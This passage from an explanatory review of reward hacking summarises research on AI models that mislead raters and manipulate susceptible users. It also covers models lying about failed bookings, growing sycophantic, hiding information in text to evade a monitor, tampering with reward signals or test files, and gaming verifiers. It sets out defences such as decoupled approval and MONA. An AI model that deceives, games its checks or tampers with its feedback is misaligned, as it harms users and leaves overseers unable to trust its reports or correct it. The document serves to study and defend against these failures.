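|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 |
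| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 |

The models' answers were correct only slightly more often than before. In the first reading experiment, raters ended up wrong 58.5 percent of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than random guessing.

Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain why raters made more errors. The error rate rose for at least 71 percent of raters in every experiment, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people. To calculate the share of wrong answers that raters approved, Wen and colleagues used only questions that both versions of the model had got wrong, which rules out the explanation that the trained model's errors fell on harder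 questions.

Training made the models' errors harder to spot. Before training, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterward it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, in one case a set of statistics that persuaded a rater. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so raters had to rely on the tests they wrote, and some wrong programs passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's own tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3 percent of the benchmark's tests but failed at least one of the rater's.

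The programming result depends partly on the reward that Wen and colleagues chose, since a model rewarded for passing simple tests will get better at passing them. The Chatbot Arena result is harder to dismiss, because it relied on a widely used source of human preferences. Both models were small even for 2024, and the raters only had to say whether an answer was correct. More detailed feedback might have been harder to exploit.

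### Models that single out susceptible users

A model usually has little information about its paid raters, but users often tell it about themselves. Many chatbots also invite users to give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This feedback costs the developer nothing, but it comes from people who have a personal interest in the conversation.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on such ratings, with other language models playing the users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked answers that encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users also asked for advice about risky choices, or for opinions on political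 questions.

The starting model had safety training and almost always behaved properly, apart from some of its advice on risky choices. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft, and to tell users that failed bookings had gone through. It also left out the dangers of risky choices and agreed with extreme political views. Models from the Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in similar ways.

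In these experiments every user rewarded bad answers. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value a difficult truth, so they then made most simulated users sensible. A minority had profiles implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when that minority was 2 percent of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This still happened when the profiles didn't mention gullibility.

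A small minority of susceptible users is enough because the model can treat each group separately. Suppose a harmful answer gains one point with a susceptible user and loses one point with anyone else. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, giving everyone the harmful answer changes the average reward by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, while giving it only to the susceptible users changes the average by +0.02. The targeted policy scores higher however small the minority is, as long as the model can recognise its members. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way, because a model that doesn't know who will grade an answer can exploit only weaknesses that raters share on average.

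This behaviour is also hard to find by testing. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on standard tests of toxicity and of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. Scores often hardly changed, even for models trained only on users who rewarded bad answers, and they did not change at all for the model trained with 2 percent susceptible users. When a test doesn't include the cues the model has learned to respond to, it measures only the model's good behaviour.

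All the users were simulated, and the researchers decided which ones would reward harmful answers, so the experiments provide little evidence about how many real users would do so. They do suggest that a model can learn to give harmful answers even if only a few users reward them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published two accounts of the problem within about a week of the release. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

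OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

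Some invented numbers show how this can happen without anyone changing the primary signal. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point less than a candid one on the primary signal, but two points more on user ratings. If user ratings have a weight of w and the primary signal has a weight of 1 − w, flattery gains

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1.

Training favours it only when w is above one third, so a modest change in weights can reverse which answer training favours.

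Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations, which run the model on prepared questions, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. No test used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results and released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

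The user trial was a weak check on a model trained with user ratings. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it shared the new reward signal's bias. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in a trial too. The expert testers judged the model against the company's guidelines for its behaviour, so their errors were more likely to differ from the users'.

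The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and to reduce the harm it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

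OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company has not published an experiment that removes only the ratings signal, so how much each change contributed is uncertain. It is also unclear how much human ratings contribute to sycophancy in general. Williams and colleagues noted in 2024 that some sycophancy may come from the text a model learns from before any human rates its answers.

### More information for raters

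OpenAI dealt with the robot hand problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. This worked because the researchers already knew about the trick and could tell what information the raters lacked.

Lang and colleagues tried correcting for the missing information instead. If the training algorithm includes a model of what a rater believes when she sees a silent log, it can account for those beliefs when it infers the reward from her choices. In their two installation examples, this produced the best policy in three of the four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, although they attribute one of the three to luck. In the fourth case, the assistant still hid its errors. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant would have discarded error messages, so no number of comparisons can reveal that the rater values the two differently.

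The correction also requires a description of each rater's beliefs, which nobody has for real people. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes in this description do little harm, but only when the raters' choices would determine the reward if the description were exact. They mention two alternatives. Developers could combine many cheap judgements with a few made by people who see everything. Raters could also ask the assistant what happened, though a model trained to answer might learn to give answers that match what people already believe.

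Giving raters more time may not be enough. In Wen and colleagues' first reading experiment, the reward model learned from people who had judged arguments without a time limit, but the trained model still misled raters who later had three minutes. This doesn't show that the untimed judgements were bad, because a reward model can add errors of its own. Recruiting more raters doesn't help if most of them share a bias, as Ghasemi and Crowley prove for learners that follow the average rating in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

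### Help from other models

Another model might catch errors that a human rater misses. Wen and colleagues list several ways a model could help, including written critiques, generated test cases and debates between models. As of 2024, most studies of these methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

Wen and colleagues tried to catch such errors with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. They adapted a method that had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On their own programming model, which had become misleading as a by-product of ordinary training, the method did little better than guessing. Success against deliberately planted deception may therefore be weak evidence that a method works on deception that training produces by accident.

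Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking task, the judge stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about failed bookings. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather, which was harder for the judge to recognise as harmful. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed much of the bad behaviour, but the chatbot still became harmful by training on borderline conversations that the judge had let through.

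Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did even less. Up to 75 percent of the training data came from standard safety datasets, and the harmful behaviour largely remained. But the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, so a developer relying on them might have thought the safety data had worked.

### Judging outcomes later

A developer can wait to find out whether an answer was good before rewarding it, instead of asking whether it looks good. Wen and colleagues provide some evidence that this helps. They also trained models on true correctness, using the benchmarks' own answers and full sets of tests. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. Since the same kind of training did much less harm when it rewarded correctness, the trouble came from rewarding what convinces people. But this comparison was possible only because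 both tasks came with answers that people had checked without a time limit, and most requests to a chatbot have no such answers.

OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help when a bad answer disappoints the user within days or weeks, but not when the user is still pleased with bad advice a month later. In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, simulated users rated the chatbot after they had acted, yet those who took the risky choice enjoyed it at first and rated the chatbot more highly. The researchers call this part of their set-up unrealistic, but the same difficulty arises with smoking, where the harm can take decades to appear.

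A longer delay also gives the model more chances to influence the person who will judge it. Williams and colleagues trained models over conversations of up to ten steps but found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They think this was because their training method became unstable over longer conversations, and they expect manipulation to become more effective as such methods improve.

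Later judgement works best when the user will discover the error regardless of what they believe. A traveller whose chatbot lied about a failed booking will find out at the airport, but will probably never find out if the chatbot also talked them out of the trip.

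## Simulated agents that can alter their own feedback

The robot that hid its failed grasps from a camera changed what its raters could see, but it could not change how they judged or how their judgements reached the training algorithm. A learner with wider access to the world might change those too. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs.

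The reward function here is the program that turns information about the world into a number. An agent can tamper with this program by rewriting its code or by influencing the human feedback used to train it. An agent can also tamper with the inputs by giving the unchanged program false information. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, and then stop driving.

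Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

D × (diamonds in the goal area) + R × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want only diamonds, so the reward for a diamond, D, should be 1 and the reward for a rock, R, should be −1. The program initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds, and a user corrects this error if the agent passes by. The agent can also switch either value between 1 and −1 by standing on a certain tile. With one diamond and two rocks, an agent that accepts the correction and brings in the diamond earns 1 per step. An agent that sets both values to 1 and brings in everything earns 3 per step, although its true reward is 1 − 2 = −1.

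In another version, the reward depends on how many diamonds the agent's camera shows in the goal area. The agent can stick small pictures of diamonds on the lens, and it gets the most reward by filling the view with them before going to the goal.

An ordinary learner may have an incentive to tamper with its reward function or with that function's inputs, because both raise its observed reward. The incentive disappears if tampering is impossible or gains nothing, for example because the reward function already gives every state the maximum reward. Tampering with the inputs can also hinder the agent, since fake pictures block its own view if it steers by the same camera that the reward function uses.

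*Tampering* has other meanings in this literature. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) uses the term for cases where RLHF comes to reinforce an unwanted behaviour, such as promoting a brand. It distinguishes this from changing the reward process to get more reward.

One remedy is for the agent to judge every plan by its current reward function, including any steps that come after the function changes. Setting both values to 1 then no longer benefits the agent. But if the agent expects its later choices to follow the new function, it has a reason to prevent any change, including a correction. In the grid, it would avoid the user and collect rocks. If it plans as though its later choices will follow the current function, it has no reason to resist the correction or change the values itself, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

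To address false inputs, Everitt and colleagues consider basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on the camera image. An agent that remembers sticking a picture on the lens can still believe that the goal area is empty. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. The arguments rest on causal diagrams, and the paper leaves testing them in practical learning systems to later work.

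### Feedback stored in movable blocks

In most simulators, the learner's actions cannot affect the channel that delivers its reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a DeepMind simulator where the agent can alter its feedback. The agent moves around a 3D world collecting apples and reads its feedback from a *register*, a physical object that stores a number.

The main type of register is a pair of blocks whose distance apart along one axis gives the number. To report a reward of 3, the simulator puts the second block 3 units from where the first block started. The agent can push, carry or throw either block. Moving the second block affects only the next reading, because the simulator then repositions it, but moving the first affects every later reading. If the agent drags the first block 50 units further away, a reward of 3 will read as 53 from then on.

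The blocks can stand for anything an agent might disturb, including a person's preferences. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games because that makes her preferences easier to satisfy.

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that feedback is *accurate*, meaning the supervisor sends the right number, and *secure*, meaning the number arrives unchanged. The boat-racing game had secure but inaccurate feedback. REALab assumes that feedback is accurate but not that it is secure, so researchers can study tampering separately from badly chosen rewards.

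The mathematical version is the *corrupt feedback MDP*. It extends the corrupt reward MDP of 2017 to other kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations or answers to questions. It consists of an ordinary MDP with the true reward, a set of queries, a set of possible replies and a corruption function c. In state s, the agent performs an action and sends a query k. The supervisor's reply is δ(s, k), but the action has meanwhile led to a new state s′, and the agent receives

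c(s′, k, δ(s, k)).

An action that moves a block can corrupt the feedback that immediately follows. The agent never sees the true reward, which is used only to evaluate the agent.

An ordinary reinforcement learner in REALab went straight to the blocks and carried them off, ignoring the apples. Kumar and colleagues regard the simulator as a minimum test. A method that fails there is a poor choice for the real world, but one that passes may still fail where there are more ways to tamper. An agent can also collect apples without finding the blocks, so in several experiments the researchers had to adjust the distance between the apples and the blocks.

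### Asking about a different action

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) change how the agent learns. Their supervisor replies with an *approval*, a number that rates a single action and already accounts for its later consequences. The agent only has to find the action with the highest approval in its current state, without adding up future rewards.

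Approval alone does not remove the incentive to tamper, because an action that moves a block can still raise its own score. *Decoupled approval* separates the action that the agent performs from the one it learns about:

1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws an action a from its policy, and independently draws a second action k from the same policy.
3. It performs a and asks the supervisor about k.
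4. The supervisor sends the approval of k, and the agent receives that number plus any corruption caused by a.
5. The training algorithm changes the probability of k according to the number received. It does not reinforce a.

The decoupled feedback in the 2017 theory was about random states, whereas these questions are about the agent's current state. A person could get much the same effect by approving each action before the agent took it, but the agent would then have to wait for her every time.

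To see why this works, suppose that the corruption adds an amount C, which depends on the performed action but not on the question. Let g(k) be the direction in which the policy's parameters must move to make k more likely, or more precisely the gradient of the logarithm of k's probability. The average update is then proportional to

E[δ(s, k) × g(k)] + E[C × g(k)],

where E means the average over the agent's random choices. Because the agent draws a and k independently, the second term equals E[C] × E[g(k)]. If π(k) is the probability of k, then

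E[g(k)] = Σ π(k) × (∇π(k) ÷ π(k)) = ∇ Σ π(k) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities add up to 1, so making some actions more likely makes others less likely, and the changes cancel. So on average, the agent learns exactly what it would have learned from uncorrupted approval, however large C is. If a and k were the same action, C and g(k) would no longer be independent, and we could not split the second term this way.

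Uesato and colleagues give an example with two actions, which we can call working and pressing a button. Working has an approval of 1. Pressing the button has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives. With ordinary feedback, pressing scores 10 and working scores 1, so the agent learns to press. With decoupled feedback, if the agent currently chooses each action half the time, these four cases are equally likely:

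| Action performed | Action asked about | Feedback received |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Press | 0 |
| Press | Work | 11 |
| Press | Press | 10 |

The average feedback is 6 for working and 5 for pressing. If the agent presses the button 90 percent of the time, the averages rise to 10 and 9, so working still averages 1 more. Individual updates become noisier, but the noise is not biased toward either action.

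The method does not punish tampering. Working wins here only because the supervisor prefers it.

### Results in REALab

Uesato and colleagues tested the method on a task with small apples worth 1 each and a large apple worth 10 behind a locked door. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to collect the small ones first. The supervisor was a neural network trained on the true reward, and it did nothing to discourage tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampered with if the feedback sent and received ever differed by more than 10.

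| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the performed action | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure feedback, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure feedback had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent probably reflects accidents. Decoupled approval matched that rate. A Q-learning version of it did worse, at 12 percent, but Q-learning on the approval of performed actions had a rate of 26 percent.

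Most of the improvement came from using approval. An agent that learned from the approval of its own actions collected apples normally until its route passed a block, which it then grabbed. It didn't detour to reach a block because it wasn't learning from future feedback. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The approval agents also had a better-informed supervisor than the ordinary learner, which received only the reward for each apple, so the table doesn't show how much short-sighted learning alone would have helped.

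Decoupling made no such difference in a second REALab task, where the supervisor had learned to disapprove of tampering and all the approval agents tampered in only 1 to 3 percent of episodes. However, decoupled agents earned more than 80 percent of the supervisor's own true reward in all 1,000 small, randomly generated worlds, while agents that learned from the approval of performed actions did so in only 35 percent of them.

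Before it was used in training, the tampering detector caught every episode of tampering by an ordinary agent it had not seen before. But when the researchers trained a new agent with a penalty from the detector, that agent eventually learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. It tampered without setting off the detector in 46 percent of episodes.

### Corruption that depends on the question

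The proof fails if an action raises the feedback only for questions about that action. Uesato and colleagues call such actions *self-aggrandizing*. For example, a personal assistant might persuade its user that gambling is wise, and she would then approve of gambling whenever the assistant asked about it.

Suppose pressing the button adds 10 only when the question is about pressing. If the agent presses with probability p, the average feedback is 1 for working and 10p for pressing. Training favours pressing when p is above 10 percent. Below that, it favours working and makes pressing rarer. This fits the researchers' suggestion that decoupled approval might still avoid tampering when self-aggrandizing actions are unlikely enough, although they have not proved this in general.

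A subtler problem can arise in Q-learning even when the corruption does not depend on the question. When the policy favours pressing, the agent both presses more often and asks about pressing more often, so most of its reports on pressing include the extra 10, while most of its reports on working come when the policy favours working and do not include it. The agent's action and its question are drawn independently at any one moment, but they become correlated over the whole of training.

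The solution is to weight each update by one divided by the probability of asking that question, much like the correction for a biased choice of audits. In the two-action example, Q-learning with this weighting learned to choose the work action in 98 of 100 runs. Without the weighting, it clearly favoured working in only 15 runs, and with ordinary approval it did so in none.

Decoupled approval also requires a supervisor who can judge the long-term consequences of actions, even actions the agent never performs. People may find this harder than judging something they have just seen. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, still lists decoupled feedback as a direction worth exploring.

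### Language models and their own reward code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that could be gamed in increasingly serious ways, from flattering a user to altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. They then tested the models on a task that was not in their training, in which the models could edit the file that calculated their reward. Some models did so in a very small share of attempts, while comparison models that had not trained on the earlier tasks did not.

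The experiment suggests that learning to game simple tasks can carry over to tampering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites it as evidence that advanced models can carry out weak forms of tampering in engineered scenarios. Because the rate was low and the tasks were artificial, the experiment is poor evidence of how often models would tamper in ordinary use. Later coding models have provided more direct cases.

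### Rewarding one step at a time

Tampering often takes more than one step. An agent may block a camera now so that it can collect more reward later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use *multi-step reward hacking* to mean strategies that need at least two steps to get the high reward.

Their method, MONA, is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains each step on

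immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. Ordinary reinforcement learning also gives a step credit for the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, an early step gains nothing by making a later reward easier to obtain, unless the overseer expects the step to be useful. The agent still learns from the approval of the action it performs, so it can still gain by misleading the overseer about that action.

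In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. The researchers scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem, and scored the program by how many of those tests it passed. If thorough tests and trivial tests both score 0.9, but the program scores 0.5 on thorough tests and 1 on trivial ones, ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests because their total is higher (1.9 against 1.4). MONA favours neither, because it counts only the tests' own score when rewarding the test-writing step.

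Ordinary training produced correct but very simple tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. The model earned a higher training reward than with MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same scores, so the difference came from how far ahead each method optimized. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave it room to improve, and they believe this affected what it explored.

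The second experiment used loan applications. The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewritten version. By design, nationality always predicted the right answer in the data, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised the model for mentioning nationality.

With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor almost never flagged the summaries, but the decisions got much worse when the researchers swapped only the nationalities. With MONA, the swap had little effect, and the model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality. The monitor's penalty did not seem to cause the hiding, since the ordinarily trained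 model still hid nationality in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of it.

The third experiment used a grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera with one box and then push both in, earning 2 points instead of 1. Each step subtracted 0.01 points, so blocking the camera increased the total reward unless it took at least 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well. Even with very inaccurate estimates, the agent performed well at some planning distances without blocking the camera.

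### Approval without looking at outcomes

MONA's approval must not depend on what happens after the agent acts. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing the approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made from it. The model being trained again learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the fixed copy responded to that tone.

This conflicts with the idea of discouraging flattery by rewarding an answer's later results, because that also gives the agent a reason to influence whatever produces or measures them. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to judge each step in advance, and would use other methods against errors confined to a single step.

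MONA also prevents the agent from learning good strategies whose value the overseer cannot see. AlphaGo's Move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn this way. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose plans people may be unable to check. In 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

Shorter steps are easier to judge but leave the agent less freedom, while a long step can contain a whole harmful plan. MONA also does not prevent a trick that needs only one step. In the programming task, the model could still have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer.

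## Coding agents trained against automatic tests

A *coding agent* is a language model that can edit files, run commands and test its own programs. Training one takes far more graded attempts than people could read, so developers usually grade them with a *verifier*, an automatic check whose pass or fail result serves as the reward. The check might run a test suite on a program or compare the answer to a maths problem with a stored solution. Researchers call this method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, and Arunkumar and colleagues credit it with the recent progress of reasoning models.

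In a common version of this training, the model makes several attempts at each task, and the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts pass. The average is 0.25, so each pass is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. Training makes the two passing attempts more likely and the other six less likely, regardless of why they passed or failed.

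A test suite is a reporter that flattery and time pressure don't affect, but its results cover only what it checks. Suppose a task asks for a program that can sort any list, and the tests try three lists. A program that just stores the sorted versions of those three lists will pass, even though it can't sort any others. Professional benchmarks have such gaps too. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a finding by Rajan (2026) that 28.5 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems, have tests that accept an incorrect fix.

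### Wrong passes, wrong failures and tampering

The program with the stored lists is a *false positive*, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. A *false negative* is a correct answer that the verifier rejects. For example, a rule that compares text might reject "0.5" because the stored solution is "1/2". In both cases the verifier runs as its developers built it. An agent that tampers changes the verifier or something it depends on, such as the test files, so the verdict is no longer evidence of whether the answer is correct.

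Incomplete tests and test files that the agent can change need different fixes. Adding tests reduces false positives, but this doesn't help if the agent can delete them. Locking the test files prevents deletion, but incorrect code can still pass if the tests don't check for the error.

Fixing false negatives can also create false positives. A developer whose rule-based verifier rejects correct answers over formatting might replace it with a language model that recognises equivalent answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared the two kinds of verifier on maths problems. At regular points in training, the researchers had GPT-4o grade the learner's answers to 1,000 training questions. When the verifier was a model fine-tuned for the job, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's grades as the learner found ways to exploit the verifier. The rule-based verifier stayed stable.

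### A list in place of a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, describe a false positive that is easy to follow. They gave language models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle lists the cars and direction of several trains and asks for a general rule that explains which ones go east. In the smallest example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car.

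Some models answered, in effect, "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west". This repeats the question without explaining anything, but it passes because the verifier only checks whether an answer gives every listed train the right direction.

Many formulas can express the same rule, so the verifier can't accept only one of them. Helff and colleagues instead check each answer a second time after renaming the trains and cars. Train 0 might become train 7, but its car is still red. The rule about red cars still works, while a list that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. They call an answer a *shortcut* if it passes the first check but fails the second.

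The experiment used 1,000 puzzles, 250 of them in the hardest group. The second column is partly assumed for OpenAI's models because OpenAI hasn't published its training methods. The last column counts both shortcuts and genuine solutions.

| Model | Trained with RLVR | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hard puzzles solved with a real rule | Hard puzzles passing the first check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
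| GPT-5 | presumably | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | presumably | 83 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5-nano | presumably | 368 | 3% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | yes | 13 | 2% | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | yes | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4.5 | presumably not | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| Ministral-3 14B | no | 0 | 7% | 7% |

GPT-5-nano would have ranked best on the hard puzzles under the first check alone, although it almost never found the rule.

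Shortcuts were rare on easy puzzles and became common as the puzzles got harder. GPT-5-mini also took more shortcuts when it reasoned more before answering, from none at low effort to 32 at medium and 83 at high, although the extra reasoning also helped it solve puzzles. Some shortcuts were harder to recognise than a plain list. GPT-5 once wrote what looked like a rule, but it only checked whether the train contained one of several cars identified by name.

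None of the models without RLVR took a shortcut. Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, but the models differ in many other ways, and two of the three OLMo models trained with RLVR took none either. Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the original check and the other with the check on renamed trains. The first copy's scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. Then its score on the original check kept rising while the other levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. The second copy's scores stayed together throughout. Only the check used as the reward differed, so it caused the gap, at least for this model and this kind of puzzle.

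Renaming can also miss an answer that merely lists the trains. It leaves colours and other attributes unchanged, so an answer could describe every eastbound train in full detail, join the descriptions with "or", and pass both checks. Testing the answer on new trains would expose the list.

### Which errors do damage

A verifier can be wrong quite often without misleading the learner. Let a be the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate. If a policy answers correctly a fraction p of the time, its average reward is

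p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p.

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, this is 0.1 + 0.7p. Better policies still get higher rewards, but the difference between them is 30 percent smaller, so learning is slower.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use known error rates to correct the reward. A correction that gives the right average replaces each reported reward r, which is 0 or 1, with

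(r − a) ÷ (1 − a − b).

In the example, a pass becomes 1.29 and a failure becomes −0.14. A correct answer passes 80 percent of the time, so its average corrected reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A wrong answer passes 10 percent of the time, so its average is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. Cai and colleagues call this the *backward* correction. Their *forward* correction adjusts the training update instead and needs only the false-negative rate. Both improved training on maths problems, with either artificial or real checking errors, and the forward version was more stable when there were many errors.

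Developers need an outside source for these rates, because a verifier's record of passes and failures doesn't show which results were wrong. Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training with a system of appeals that uses a small language model.

The formula assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. But in the train puzzles, an ordinary wrong rule almost always fails, while a list always passes. A correction based on the average rate would give the list a reward of more than 1, like any other pass. The average rate would also rise as the learner produced more lists, so an estimate from before training would soon be out of date.

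This helps to explain why studies of verifier errors seem to disagree. Plesner and colleagues, whose work Arunkumar and colleagues review, found that training could tolerate error rates of more than 10 percent. Mitsuhashi and colleagues added false positives and false negatives at random to a set of school maths problems and found the false negatives more harmful. But when Egashira and colleagues added systematic errors, the results ranged from a delay to a complete collapse, and the overall error rate didn't predict which would happen.

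The access-control experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues suggests that *selection error* is a better predictor. Selection error is the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half. They measured it for each verifier before using that verifier to train a model. The model's true reward at the start was 0.731.

| Verifier | Selection error | Reported reward after training | True reward after training |
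|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | same as true | 0.871 |
| Rewards every relevant feature cited, ignores irrelevant ones | 0.132 | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The two middle verifiers are *optimistic*, meaning they score explanations above their true reward on average. Both led the model to pad its explanations with irrelevant features, so the padding seen with the sufficiency check doesn't depend on that check's formula.

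The verifier in the last row was no better than chance at picking the better explanation, yet it did less damage. The model already got nearly every decision right, so in 137 of the 150 steps all its attempts passed. Each attempt's reward then equalled its group's average, which left training with nothing to reinforce. A verifier with errors the learner can exploit may do more harm than one that gives it no information.

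The sufficiency check did harm in all ten replication runs. The size of the harm varied, and it exceeded two standard errors in seven of them. Measuring selection error also requires examples whose true quality is known, and most developers have no way to calculate true quality exactly.

### How often models hack

In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that recent frontier models were hacking its tests. It also tried telling a model not to, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results. With the original instructions, the model hacked in 80 percent of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference. "Please do not reward hack" lowered the rate to 70 percent, as did a longer message explaining that researchers would use the work against Alzheimer's disease and needed a solution without shortcuts. When asked to use only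 methods the task's designer had probably intended, the model hacked in 95 percent of attempts.

These figures are all multiples of five, which is consistent with METR having made 20 attempts with each wording. If so, 70 and 80 percent differ by only two attempts, too few to rank the instructions. But none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour. A separate small test, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, used four scenarios, including one adapted from METR's. Of the five models tested, OpenAI's o3 hacked by far the most, often even when told not to.

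Rates from 2026 are also high on some tasks. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 percent of its runs on an early version of one coding benchmark. In June, the software company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another coding benchmark, and concluded that in 63 percent of the successful attempts, Opus 4.8 had looked up a known fix instead of working one out.

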